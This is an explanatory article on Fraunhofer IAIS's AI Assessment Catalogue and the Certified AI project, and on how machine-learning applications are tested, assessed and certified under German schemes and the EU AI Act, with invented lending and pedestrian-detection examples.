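# Fraunhofer IAIS: the AI Assessment Catalogue and the certification of trustworthy AI

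## The institute and its research on testing machine learning

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) is a German institute for applied research in artificial intelligence. It is based at Birlinghoven Castle in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and employs about 350 people. In AI governance it is known for the AI Assessment Catalogue, a guideline for developing and examining machine-learning applications, first published in July 2021. It also led Certified AI, a project that ran from 2021 to 2026 and aimed to make such examinations a basis for certificates. Both address the problem of establishing whether a machine-learning model can be trusted. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants, or a hospital that uses one to read scans, needs to know this, and so do the applicants and patients, who have only the provider's assurance.

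### From data mining to AI assurance

The castle was once the seat of GMD, Germany's national research centre for computing. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the country's large organisation for applied research, absorbed GMD in 2001. In 2006, according to its official history, Fraunhofer merged two former GMD institutes, one for autonomous intelligent systems (AIS) and one for media communication (IMK), into IAIS. The merged institute started on 1 July with more than 200 staff and worked on robots, virtual reality and, above all, the analysis of large data sets. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Jahresbericht 2005/2006*, its first annual report, describes a model that used about 100,000 traffic counts to estimate how many people pass along some four million stretches of German street. The advertising trade used the estimates to price billboards.

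According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Organization* page, Stefan Wrobel, who signed that report with Thomas Christaller, is the director, and Dirk Hecker is his deputy. Maximilian Poretschkin, a physicist who came to the institute from the consultancy Bain & Company, leads the work on trustworthy AI. In February 2025 his group became the institute's sixth department, called AI Assurance and Assessments.

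The institute also helps lead several larger networks, according to its profile (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2026). It manages KI.NRW, the AI competence platform of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, under which Certified AI ran. It is one of four leading partners in the Lamarr Institute, a centre for basic research in machine learning. It also coordinates the Fraunhofer Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance, which pools the work of more than 30 Fraunhofer institutes.

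Fraunhofer institutes receive base funding from the federal and state governments in a ratio of 90 to 10. They also compete for publicly funded projects and earn money from companies through contract research and licences. Fraunhofer's *Finances* puts base funding at around 30 per cent of contract research across the whole organisation; in 2025 industry brought in €966 million and publicly funded projects €1,254 million. Individual institutes can differ widely from the average. In 2006 industry covered 33 per cent of the operating budget at AIS and only 7 per cent at IMK.

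An institute with this kind of budget has to find customers, which matters when it also writes the criteria for trustworthy AI. The catalogue is free, but Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* advertises tailored test requirements, assessments that end in a scientific report, help with the EU AI Act, and training. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) lists courses for data scientists who want to specialise in trustworthy AI or in the AI Act, and another for certified AI managers; according to the same slides, companies have had to train their staff in AI since February 2025. The institute announced a new service for companies in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force (Fraunhofer IAIS, *»AI Act« als Chance*, 2024). Poretschkin has also headed the working group on testing and certification for the AI standardisation roadmap of DIN, the German Institute for Standardization.

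The institute gains if regulators demand more assessments, and also if the standards resemble its catalogue. This doesn't make the criteria wrong. People who examine AI systems for a living probably know better than most where such systems fail, and anyone may read, criticise or use the catalogue free of charge. But it is a reason to give less weight to the institute's statements about itself. *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), Fraunhofer IAIS's press release on the new department, calls the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany. Because the institute is describing its own product, only evidence from outside the institute can confirm that claim.

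### Why learned behaviour resists ordinary testing

Conventional software applies rules that a programmer has written, so a tester can check each small unit against its rule and combine the results to judge the whole program. Machine learning developers instead give a model many examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit. The finished model may hold billions of these numbers, and none of them corresponds to a requirement that a tester could look up.

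Poretschkin writes in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that testers can usually examine a neural network only as a whole. They also have no obvious way of telling when they have tested enough, because inputs such as images from a street camera can vary in a practically unlimited number of ways. For some network designs and tightly specified inputs, mathematicians can prove limits on what the network will output, but for many applications such proofs are not yet practical. Poretschkin also points out that test results can become outdated. Some models go on learning while in use, and even a model that has stopped learning can start to fail when its surroundings change and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

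A model that scores well in the laboratory can perform worse in practice, even if the model itself has not changed. *Assessing AI Trustworthiness* (Wrobel, 2022) recounts the case of a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which had matched human experts with an accuracy above 90 per cent. The system rejected more than a fifth of the scans over eight months in eleven clinics in Thailand because the images were poor. Staff had to retake images and look after the waiting patients, and cloud processing added delays. Cases like this are a good reason to examine what the catalogue calls the AI application, meaning the whole mapping from input to output in a given context of use, including the ordinary software around the model.

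### Testing, assessment and certification

Several terms in this field are easily confused. Testing means running a model on chosen inputs and measuring its outputs. An assessment is a judgement on whether an application meets criteria suited to its use. It draws on tests as well as documents, design decisions and arrangements for operation. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Conformity assessment is a legal procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. High-risk systems are those in the uses or products for which the Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban.

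An assessment does not have to lead to a certificate. Wrobel describes one that the institute carried out for a media company. The company had built a prototype that wrote football reports from live match data. The assessors focused on reliability, transparency, and autonomy and control, and gave the company a list of risks and weaknesses with recommendations.

Assessors can also examine either a company's processes or a particular product. A process assessment covers how a company develops and runs its AI, on the assumption that good processes lead to good applications. A product assessment checks whether one application works and whether its developers have dealt with its main risks. Poretschkin classes the catalogue as product assessment. Each approach can miss problems that the other would catch. A company with exemplary documentation may still ship a detector that overlooks people at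 dusk, and a sound detector may deteriorate if the company using it never monitors it. CertAI, an assessment service of the reinsurer Munich Re with IAIS as its technology partner, covers both processes and products.

The depth of an assessment should depend on what is at stake. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a white paper of May 2023 on testing tools, outlines three levels of assurance. At level 1, the assessor works from documentation, for instance with the help of the catalogue. Level 2 adds technical tests by qualified assessors. Level 3 adds a formal argument that the developers have reduced every AI risk. The levels are meant to limit costs, since assessing every application at full depth would make most of them too expensive to compete in the market.

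### Six dimensions and an argument for safety

The plan to certify AI applications predates the catalogue. In May 2019 the institute and the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, announced that they would develop a catalogue that technical inspection bodies could use to assess AI applications. That July, a team from computer science, law and philosophy published a white paper. Markus Gabriel of the University of Bonn was responsible for the philosophy and Frauke Rostalski of the University of Cologne for the law.

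Fraunhofer IAIS's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2019), the press release on that paper, lists the questions a certifier would ask: whether the application treats everyone concerned fairly, whether the user keeps effective control of it, whether people can understand its decisions, and whether it is reliable, secure against attacks and accidents, and protects sensitive information. The catalogue later arranged these concerns into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Experts chose these dimensions with EU recommendations as a guide, and no experiment shows that six is the right number. The list is useful because a developer who has to address each dimension separately can't offer a high accuracy score as evidence of fairness. The dimensions can still conflict with each other or with other interests.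 The release mentions one such conflict, between transparency and trade secrets, which it says developers must balance.

The release also announced that a first version of the catalogue would appear by the beginning of 2020 and that certification would then begin. The catalogue appeared about a year and a half late.

KI Absicherung ("AI safeguarding"), a research project on pedestrian detection for automated driving, addressed how to show that a model is safe enough, which a list of dimensions to assess does not cover. Fraunhofer IAIS says it led the project. The project worked on assurance cases, which are structured arguments for safety. An assurance case is arranged as a tree. The top claim might be that a detector is acceptably safe on a defined set of roads. Narrower claims below it are together meant to support it, for instance that the detector copes with rain or with people who are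 partly hidden. The branches end in evidence, such as test results, properties of the training data, or a second sensor that catches some of the misses. Engineers often draw these trees in a fixed notation, the Goal Structuring Notation, so that a reviewer can spot a claim with no support beneath it.

The tree shows only the dangers that someone thought to include. In 2023 the white paper on testing tools described assurance cases as a subject of research and not yet established for all AI models, so the top level of the paper's own scale is partly an aspiration.

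*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey that grew out of KI Absicherung, collects practical methods for producing the evidence needed to assess AI systems. It organizes methods for detecting, measuring or reducing known weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Related research aims to prevent these weaknesses earlier. Christian Bauckhage and others at the institute have written on informed machine learning, in which developers build existing knowledge, such as physical laws, into the training. The German automotive project KI Wissen did this for driving, while its sister project KI Delta Learning looked for ways to adapt a trained model to new conditions without retraining it from scratch.

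### Looking for the places where a model fails

The institute's testing tools are based on a method that Poretschkin outlines in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). Testers first specify what the system is for and which inputs it may receive. They then describe those inputs by attributes that people can understand, such as the time of day or how much of a pedestrian is visible. Finally, they search for combinations of attributes on which the model performs poorly.

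An example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Suppose a detector finds 9,500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, or 95 per cent. The test set includes 400 pedestrians who are partly hidden and walking at dusk, and the detector finds only 240 of them, or 60 per cent. It finds 9,260 of the other 9,600, or about 96.5 per cent. The partly hidden pedestrians at dusk make up 4 per cent of the test set but 32 per cent of the misses (160 of 500). This weakness is not visible in the overall score, and the detector would do much worse than 95 per cent in a car driven mainly on winter evenings.

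With 400 people in the group, the 60 per cent figure is accurate to about 5 percentage points either way, but the margin would be more than 20 points if the group had only 20 people. Checking many combinations of attributes can also flag weaknesses that don't exist. Ten attributes with three values each yield 405 combinations of two values, and a statistical test that raises a false alarm one time in twenty would flag about 20 of them in a model with no weak spots.

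A more basic obstacle is that ordinary data sets seldom record the attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is half hidden or what colour a car is. Testers therefore often use images from a driving simulator, which has complete information about the scenes it draws. They still need to confirm any weakness they find this way on images of real streets.

ScrutinAI, the best documented of the tools, relies on a human expert to do the searching. It shows the model's predictions alongside the images and their attributes, in tables, plots and views that the expert can filter with typed queries. The expert notices a pattern, forms a hypothesis about it, examines the relevant subset, and then passes the finding to the developers or begins again. Fraunhofer's *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023) gives the example of a tester checking whether a model detects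 all kinds of abnormalities in CT images equally well. The expert contributes medical knowledge that no automatic procedure has, but the result also depends on which expert does the analysis.

RuleCreator automates the search when the data is in table form. The tester names a failure, and the program looks for conditions under which it is frequent. The white paper on testing tools gives the hypothetical example of a speech recogniser that fails when the speaker is male and has a Frisian accent. Testers can set how many cases a rule must account for and how many false alarms they will accept, which offers some protection against the chance findings described above.

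Both tools need data that already contain the failure. The institute's fuzzing tool instead makes new data by altering test inputs at random in ways that suit the application. It keeps an altered input if the model gets it wrong, or if the input activates parts of the network that earlier tests had not. The tool repeats this until it finds a critical error or uses up the testing budget. The white paper suggests that the share of neurons activated so far could indicate when testing is reasonably complete. That seems optimistic, because tests can activate every neuron and still miss a combination of activations that makes the network fail.

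No search finds every error, so the institute also works on models that estimate their own uncertainty. In one illustration, a driving system reports four objects, two of which don't exist. Both false objects have high uncertainty, so the system can discard them. The approach fails if the model assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction. According to the white paper, the estimates should therefore be well calibrated, which means that predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time.

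The white paper explains these tools with diagrams and screenshots but gives no measured results, so it is hard to tell how much they help in practice. It does not report how many weaknesses testers found with ScrutinAI, or how their results compare with those of testers who worked without it. A simple experiment would be to plant known weaknesses in a model, give it to two groups of testers, let only one group use the tool, and count the weaknesses each group finds.

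## Assessing an AI application with the catalogue

The AI Assessment Catalogue is more than 160 pages long. According to its download page, Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog*, its purpose is to turn abstract quality standards into criteria for a particular application. The English translation, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), divides the assessment into two phases. The assessor first works down from possible harms to criteria for the application, then works back up from the evidence to an overall judgement.

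The institute published a new edition in December 2026, when Certified AI ended. According to idw's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), a press release on the project's results, the new edition draws on trials with companies and relates the criteria to the EU AI Act. The release lists the same six dimensions as before. It also reports more than 7,000 downloads of the German and English versions combined since 2021. That is a lot for a technical guideline, though many of the people who downloaded it may never have used it for an assessment. The steps below come from the 2021 text.

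### Drawing the boundary

The assessor first has to decide what belongs to the application. Its core is the machine-learning model, which forms the AI component together with the processing steps directly before and after it. The catalogue uses the term "embedding" for the ordinary software around the AI component that supplies the component's inputs, checks its outputs and acts on them. In a car that detects pedestrians, for example, the AI application includes the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the route planner.

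Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to repay, and a rule in ordinary software turns the estimate into an approval or a rejection. An assessor who looked only at the model would miss a badly chosen cut-off in that rule.

The developers then write a short profile of the application for the assessor. It describes the problem the application solves, its inputs and outputs, how people supervise it, and whether it keeps learning while in use. It also lists settings where the application should not be used. The assessment excludes code quality and hardware security because they are not specific to AI.

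### Rating what is at stake

The next step is to rate the protection requirement in each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for protecting ordinary IT systems. A dimension rated low needs no further assessment.

For fairness, the catalogue rates automated lending high because it controls access to an essential service. It rates speech recognition medium and the prediction of machine failures low. For autonomy and control, the rating depends on how strongly the application affects what people perceive and do. The catalogue rates a program that identifies plants low and a doll that simulates human conversation medium. It gives a high rating to a program that alters carers' voices so that patients with dementia believe they are talking to a relative.

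The protection requirement for reliability can never be rated low. If an application could fail without appreciable damage, its owner could replace it with a program that produces random outputs, and assessing it would be pointless.

A mistaken low rating matters because nobody looks at that dimension again. One of the catalogue's own examples could lead to this mistake. It lists personalised advertising as low for fairness, yet its definition of "low" excludes applications that process data revealing a person's age or gender, as much personalised advertising does. Personalising advertisements for jobs or housing also affects who hears about those openings. An assessor who followed the example instead of the definition would skip a real risk.

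### From risks to criteria

The assessor works through every risk area in each dimension rated medium or high. Each dimension has two to five risk areas, and the catalogue has 19 in total.

| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness | fairness; control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control | division of tasks between people and the application; information and empowerment of users and affected people |
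| Transparency | transparency for users and affected people; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
| Reliability | standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics |
| Safety and security | functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
| Data protection | personal data; business-relevant information; control of dynamics |

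In each area, the developers identify the risks that matter for their application and set objectives that define when the remaining risk would be acceptable. The seriousness of an error depends on the use, so misreading handwriting is a nuisance in a program that suggests how to complete a word but a serious problem in one that reads signatures on contracts. The catalogue does not list every risk, and developers and assessors are expected to look for others.

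The next step is to set criteria, with numbers where possible. Each criterion has an identifier, such as [FN-R-FN-CR-01]. The first FN stands for the fairness dimension, R for risk area, the second FN for the risk area, also called fairness, and CR-01 for its first criterion. Under this criterion, the developers must define the groups that might be disadvantaged, choose a mathematical definition of fairness, set a target range for it, and justify each choice.

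The catalogue lists 19 definitions of fairness. The bank in the example picks equal opportunity, which means that applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The share of creditworthy applicants it rejects may differ by at most 5 percentage points between two groups, A and B. Under reliability, the bank requires at least 87 per cent of all decisions to be correct. All the figures in the lending example are invented.

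### Measures and evidence

The developers now have to show that they meet the criteria. The catalogue groups possible measures by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the embedding, or the application in operation. The bank could check whether group B is underrepresented in its training data, change what the training procedure optimises, adjust the approval cut-off, and monitor decisions after launch.

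Each measure has a label showing the evidence it requires. "Do" means documentation, "Te" a test report and "Pr" a description of a process, and some measures require more than one of these. Developers need not take every measure in the catalogue, but the measures they do take must together reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An assessor may rely on the developers' test results or run independent tests.

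Five of the six dimensions have a risk area called control of dynamics, which covers what can go wrong after the assessment. Poretschkin and colleagues use the term model drift for harm from continued learning, for example when new training data carries the prejudices of the users who labelled it. They call harm from changes in the application's surroundings concept drift. For example, a new law might forbid insurers to set premiums by gender, making a previously acceptable model unacceptable. The bank would therefore have to set how often it repeats its fairness tests and name people to watch for changes in the law.

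An application can pass the assessment before it goes into operation. At that point the assessor can judge only whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient. A later assessment should check whether the monitoring works in practice.

### Reaching a verdict

The bank tests its first model on 1,000 past applicants, 700 of them creditworthy. (This is a simplification, because a bank seldom learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.) The model does not meet the fairness criterion, so the developers retrain it.

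| | First model | Retrained model | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants rejected, group A | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | – |
| Creditworthy applicants rejected, group B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | – |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 1 point | at most 5 points |
| Other applicants wrongly approved | 30 of 300 | 72 of 300 | – |
| Accuracy | 88% | 86% | at least 87% |

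Retraining removes the unfairness as the bank defined it, but lowers accuracy below the bank's own criterion. In 1,000 decisions, the retrained model wrongly rejects 22 fewer people and wrongly approves 42 more, a net increase of 20 errors.

The developers record this shortfall of one point in the overall assessment of the risk area for standard cases. In the summary of the reliability dimension, they must then classify the remaining risk as negligible, acceptable but not negligible, or unacceptable. The last step is an assessment across all dimensions, in which Poretschkin and colleagues accept a shortfall if it is within reasonable limits and the developers can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

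The bank could argue that fairness has a high protection requirement and reliability, say, only a medium one. It could add that it had tried giving group B's records more weight, collecting more data and moving the cut-off, and that no version met both criteria. An assessor might well accept that. If the bank had only retrained the model once, it couldn't justify calling the shortfall unavoidable, and the assessor should reject the argument. The assessor should also ask about the 42 additional people who now receive loans they can't repay, because the bank isn't the only one harmed by those errors.

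Automatic failure would be simpler, but it would give developers a reason to set their criteria low from the start. It would also treat small differences as more certain than they are. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 86 per cent has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the shortfall could be chance. The 1-point gap between the groups has a margin of about 5 points, so the bank's success on fairness is also uncertain. However, the flexible approach allows a skilful writer to explain away a shortfall that matters.

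### Why two assessors can disagree

The catalogue sets no universal thresholds. Poretschkin and colleagues explain that a minimum suitable for one application would be too lax or too strict for another. They cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a BLEU score of at least 35 for machine translations of social media posts and at least 45 for those of medical letters. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a machine translation matches a human one.

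That seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it leaves a great deal to judgement.

Suppose 100 of the 300 applicants who would not repay are in group A and 200 are in group B, and the retrained model wrongly approves 24 per cent of these applicants in each group. It then approves 474 of the 600 applicants in group A (79 per cent) and 230 of the 400 in group B (57.5 per cent). An assessor who defines fairness as equal approval rates, another definition on the catalogue's list, would find a gap of more than 21 points and fail the model, while an assessor using the bank's definition would pass it. Both assessors could be competent and follow every step. The catalogue makes them write down their reasons, so a reader can see where they disagree, but it contains no rule for deciding between them.

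### A trial by outsiders

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) reports the most detailed independent trial of the catalogue among the sources considered here. The researchers, based in Graz, Austria, applied it to RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The researchers drew the boundary around the part that receives the images and returns the emotions.

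They rated transparency and "safety and security" low, and the other four dimensions medium. To limit the scope, they examined only fairness and reliability. The system failed on both because its documentation and robustness tests were incomplete and nobody had defined groups or measures for fairness. Its developers had long since moved on to other work, so the team could record the faults but not have them fixed.

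For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt a model that classifies four emotions, then improved it using the catalogue as a guide. Before the improvements, the rebuilt model was right about 54 per cent of the time. Technical tests showed that its average confidence was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from a blind guess. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not reveal this, which is a good argument for adding tests to an assessment based on documents.

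The team enlarged the network from about 1,700 adjustable numbers to more than 300,000, added a third set of images, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They also labelled the images by gender, race and age group, which they needed to do to measure fairness. The new model reached an accuracy of 68 per cent, above the 60 per cent they required, and a confidence of 79 per cent. Accuracy was 70 per cent for women and 66 per cent for men, and it ranged from 62 per cent for African-American faces to nearly 70 per cent for Caucasian ones. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system now met the catalogue's requirements in both dimensions.

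The improvement is evidence that the catalogue can help developers find and fix faults, but the passing verdict is open to doubt. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 46 per cent, against more than 68 per cent in every younger group. The team could not find more training images of older people and pointed out that older people are not the installation's main audience. This accuracy may be good enough for an art installation, where an error sends the film down the wrong path. The team says other uses would require a solution first. Still, the case shows how much a verdict can depend on the assessor's view of what is acceptable.

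The confidence figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because neither model seems well calibrated. The first model's confidence was far too low, and the new one's appears too high, at 79 per cent against an accuracy of 68 per cent. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the gain of 14 points is only approximate. The team was also assessing its own system, in two of the four dimensions it had rated medium.

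### Thorough but cumbersome

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI that its authors knew of, but also cumbersome because of its size. It is cumbersome partly because it is arranged by dimension. A developer checking the training data has to consult all six dimensions, since each has its own measures for data.

Autischer and colleagues in Graz had the same difficulty in practice. They found the catalogue thorough and praised how it separates the model from the surrounding system. But it took them a long time to complete, some questions were nearly duplicates, and they found guidance on how to answer lacking. They compared it with a guide by the public audit institutions of five European countries, which puts all questions about data in one place. That guide may be quicker to use, but its looser structure requires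 more expertise from the auditor.

They also noted that the catalogue relies on documentation, never directly on code. A company can therefore be assessed without disclosing its software, but a project that consists of little more than code is almost impossible to assess.

### Foundation models and agents

The 2021 text is written for applications with a single AI component. Assessors can use it to examine several components one by one, but it does not cover how they interact. It also predates the spread of foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are large, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

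In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) extend the method to foundation models but still assess the application. They compare this to programmers who let a model write some of their code but still test the finished software against its specification. A bank building a loan adviser on a foundation model would likewise first define the adviser's task and domain, analyse the risks and choose metrics. It would only then select a model, gather test data, develop and test the application, and monitor it in use.

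This does not show whether the foundation model itself is trustworthy. The institute's usual testing method begins with a description of the inputs a system may receive, which Mock and colleagues consider practically impossible for a model that accepts almost any text. Developers instead use benchmarks, which compare models on standard tasks but may have little to do with the bank's customers. A proper examination would need the model provider's cooperation, and according to the white paper, powerful providers will probably give it only under pressure from regulators or the market. The models are also very sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so the bank would have to test again if it rewrote them.

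Drawing the boundary of an application is even harder for agents, because the assessor has to allow for tools and information that the agent selects only while it is running. In the design that Mock and colleagues describe, the model produces a command for another program, such as one to look up a fact or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the command, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

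Testing the parts separately doesn't establish how the whole will behave. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82 per cent of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake or make it worse. The 2021 procedure leaves out this interaction. In the December 2026 press release carried by idw, Poretschkin describes systems that plan and act on their own as a new challenge for assessors, and the results of Certified AI as a starting point for developing solutions.

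## From an assessment to a certificate and to EU conformity

At the end of its assessment, the bank in the lending example has a file of criteria, test results and reasons, including why an accuracy of 86 per cent should pass when the bank had asked for 87. The file may satisfy the bank's own board, but it is not a certificate without confirmation from an independent body. *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a white paper by Kutz, Göbels and colleagues elsewhere in Fraunhofer, points out that voluntary certificates were possible even before the EU adopted the AI Act, because a private body can confirm that private requirements are met.

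### What the bank's file lacks

The bank wrote its own requirements. Another bank could ask for 80 per cent, pass, and hold a certificate with the same wording, so a certifier needs requirements that several parties have agreed on. It also needs tests that give the same result when a second team repeats them. The certifier has to be competent and independent of the bank, so it can't judge a model it has helped improve. Others, such as supervisors, insurers or customers, also have to accept the certificate in place of their own checks.

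The independence requirement is awkward for Fraunhofer IAIS because it sells both advice and assessments. Its more natural role is to develop criteria and tests and leave certification to others. The 2019 plan already suggested this division of work, since technical inspection bodies were to use the catalogue.

### What Certified AI delivered

Arne Schönbohm, then president of the BSI, and Stefan Wrobel signed a cooperation agreement on 24 November 2020. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020), they wanted to develop test procedures for products and processes as a possible basis for technical standards. Certified AI was the first large project under the agreement, and Wrobel announced that the first tests with companies would take place in 2021.

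The state of North Rhine-Westphalia funded the project, which started in March 2021. It was originally due to end in February 2026 and was extended to December 2026, according to *Certified AI*, the project page of the standards institute DIN. The University of Cologne covered law, the University of Bonn computer science and philosophy, and RWTH Aachen economics. DIN was responsible for the link to standards. The BSI was an associated partner, as were about 25 organisations from industries such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade.

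To agree on requirements, the partners developed the six dimensions into more specific test criteria. DIN helped organise "user circles", in which companies and other interested parties discussed the results and checked them against real uses. According to the 2020 announcement, members of these circles were to state what they needed, set criteria and benchmarks, and carry out pilot tests. Companies know which tests are workable, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass. Formal standards committees have the same problem, but they at least have rules for reaching consensus and for public comment. The conclusions of a user circle are not binding.

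According to idw, the project also developed a uniform procedure for specifying what is under test, a test platform, and prototype tools for examining models and data, which the partners tried out with companies from several industries. The uniform procedure is useful because two assessors who draw the boundary of an application differently are not testing the same thing. The trials show that companies can use the tools, but not that the results are repeatable. To show that, two teams would have to assess the same application separately and compare their verdicts.

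The results that idw lists do not include a certificate. Fabian Malms, who led the project at the institute, describes the outcome as a methodological and technical basis for future test laboratories, which would help to develop, test and certify AI systems. The partners also produced analyses of the economic potential of certification and its legal and ethical context, and a white paper on conformity assessment from a company's point of view. In 2019 the institute had expected certification to begin in 2020. Nearly seven years later the project had built much of what a certifier would need, but the published results do not mention any body that certifies against its criteria or any authority that has agreed to recognise the outcome.

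Some of the delay is excusable. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, and a company that bought a certificate in 2022 might have found that the law required something else.

### The inspection companies start selling certificates

Germany's TÜV organisations, the technical inspection companies best known for testing cars, will put their first joint AI certification programme into regular operation in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's release of 26 November 2026, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege were the three partners in the pilot.

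*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certifications that customers can choose from. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, inspectors examine the risks of a particular use and check, from documents and on site, how the provider limits them. AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs. The progression from documents to technical tests resembles the institute's own levels of assurance, but does not include the formal argument found at the highest level.

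Unlike the Certified AI research project, the TÜV programme has a name that the public knows and inspectors whose job is to issue certificates. But it has not yet shown what its requirements contain, and the final criteria have still to take in the experience from the pilot. Anyone can already download the catalogue and criticise it.

The TÜV organisations support their case with a survey of 1,009 people, of whom 73 per cent considered voluntary certificates from independent bodies important. When asked whom they would trust with safety tests, 55 per cent chose independent testing organisations and 6 per cent chose the manufacturers. That gap is large, although the association that published the survey represents the companies selling the certificates, and the respondents did not have to pay for any.

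Companies can buy a certificate before 2027. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a company release, advertises one from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, the University of Linz and a software research centre in Hagenberg. TRUSTIFAI has its own scheme, called TRUSTED AI.

### The route into standards

A private scheme can gain wider authority if its content enters a standard. Under the AI Act, once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, systems built to that standard receive a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the requirements the standard covers. People who help write such a standard therefore influence how companies comply with the Act.

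The institute's clearest role is in the German Standardization Roadmap on AI, which DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE published in 2020 and revised in 2022. The evidence is Maximilian Poretschkin's position as head of the working group on testing and certification. But the roadmap lists standards that are still needed, so products cannot be certified against it. Kutz and colleagues count 116 such needs in the 2022 edition.

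CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes the European standards for the AI Act, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee for AI. There is little evidence that the institute has contributed to either committee's work. DIN promises to transfer relevant results of Certified AI into suitable European and international activities, but the project page names no committee, expert or resulting standard. A committee's membership list, or a published standard with an editor from the institute, would establish a contribution.

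The evidence for Fraunhofer IAIS's role in MISSION KI, a national initiative funded by the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport, comes from the institute itself. In August 2024 it reported that it was contributing its knowledge to a partnership that was developing and testing AI quality standards and planned a voluntary quality label. The statement shows that the institute participated, but not which parts of the resulting standard it produced.

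### Who checks a high-risk system

None of these voluntary certificates replaces the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires before a provider sells a high-risk system or puts it into service. Who carries out that assessment depends on the kind of system.

The bank would assess its own compliance with the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging whether people are creditworthy, and Article 43 prescribes internal control for all of them except biometrics. Under this procedure, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that development and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system. No outside review is required, so an independent assessment would be voluntary.

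The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose provider may choose internal control only after applying harmonised standards in full, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue where standards are missing. Otherwise the provider must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and can run its own tests.

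This rule affects RIOT, the art installation that reads emotions from faces, because the Act groups emotion recognition with biometrics. The Graz researchers' second paper is titled *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but if RIOT counts as high-risk and no harmonised standard is available, its developers could not certify it themselves, however carefully they had followed the catalogue.

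AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. That procedure often involves a notified body. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026 that amends the Act, the European Union clarified that adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Manufacturers may still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

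The amendment also affects notified bodies. Those already designated under product law may assess the AI in such products under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Authorities will designate bodies for particular types of AI, using a list of codes. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", so a body could in principle be designated to assess agents, for which the 2021 catalogue has no procedure.

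### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because standards, other guidance and the national authorities were late. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dates from 22 July 2026, eleven days before the original deadline.

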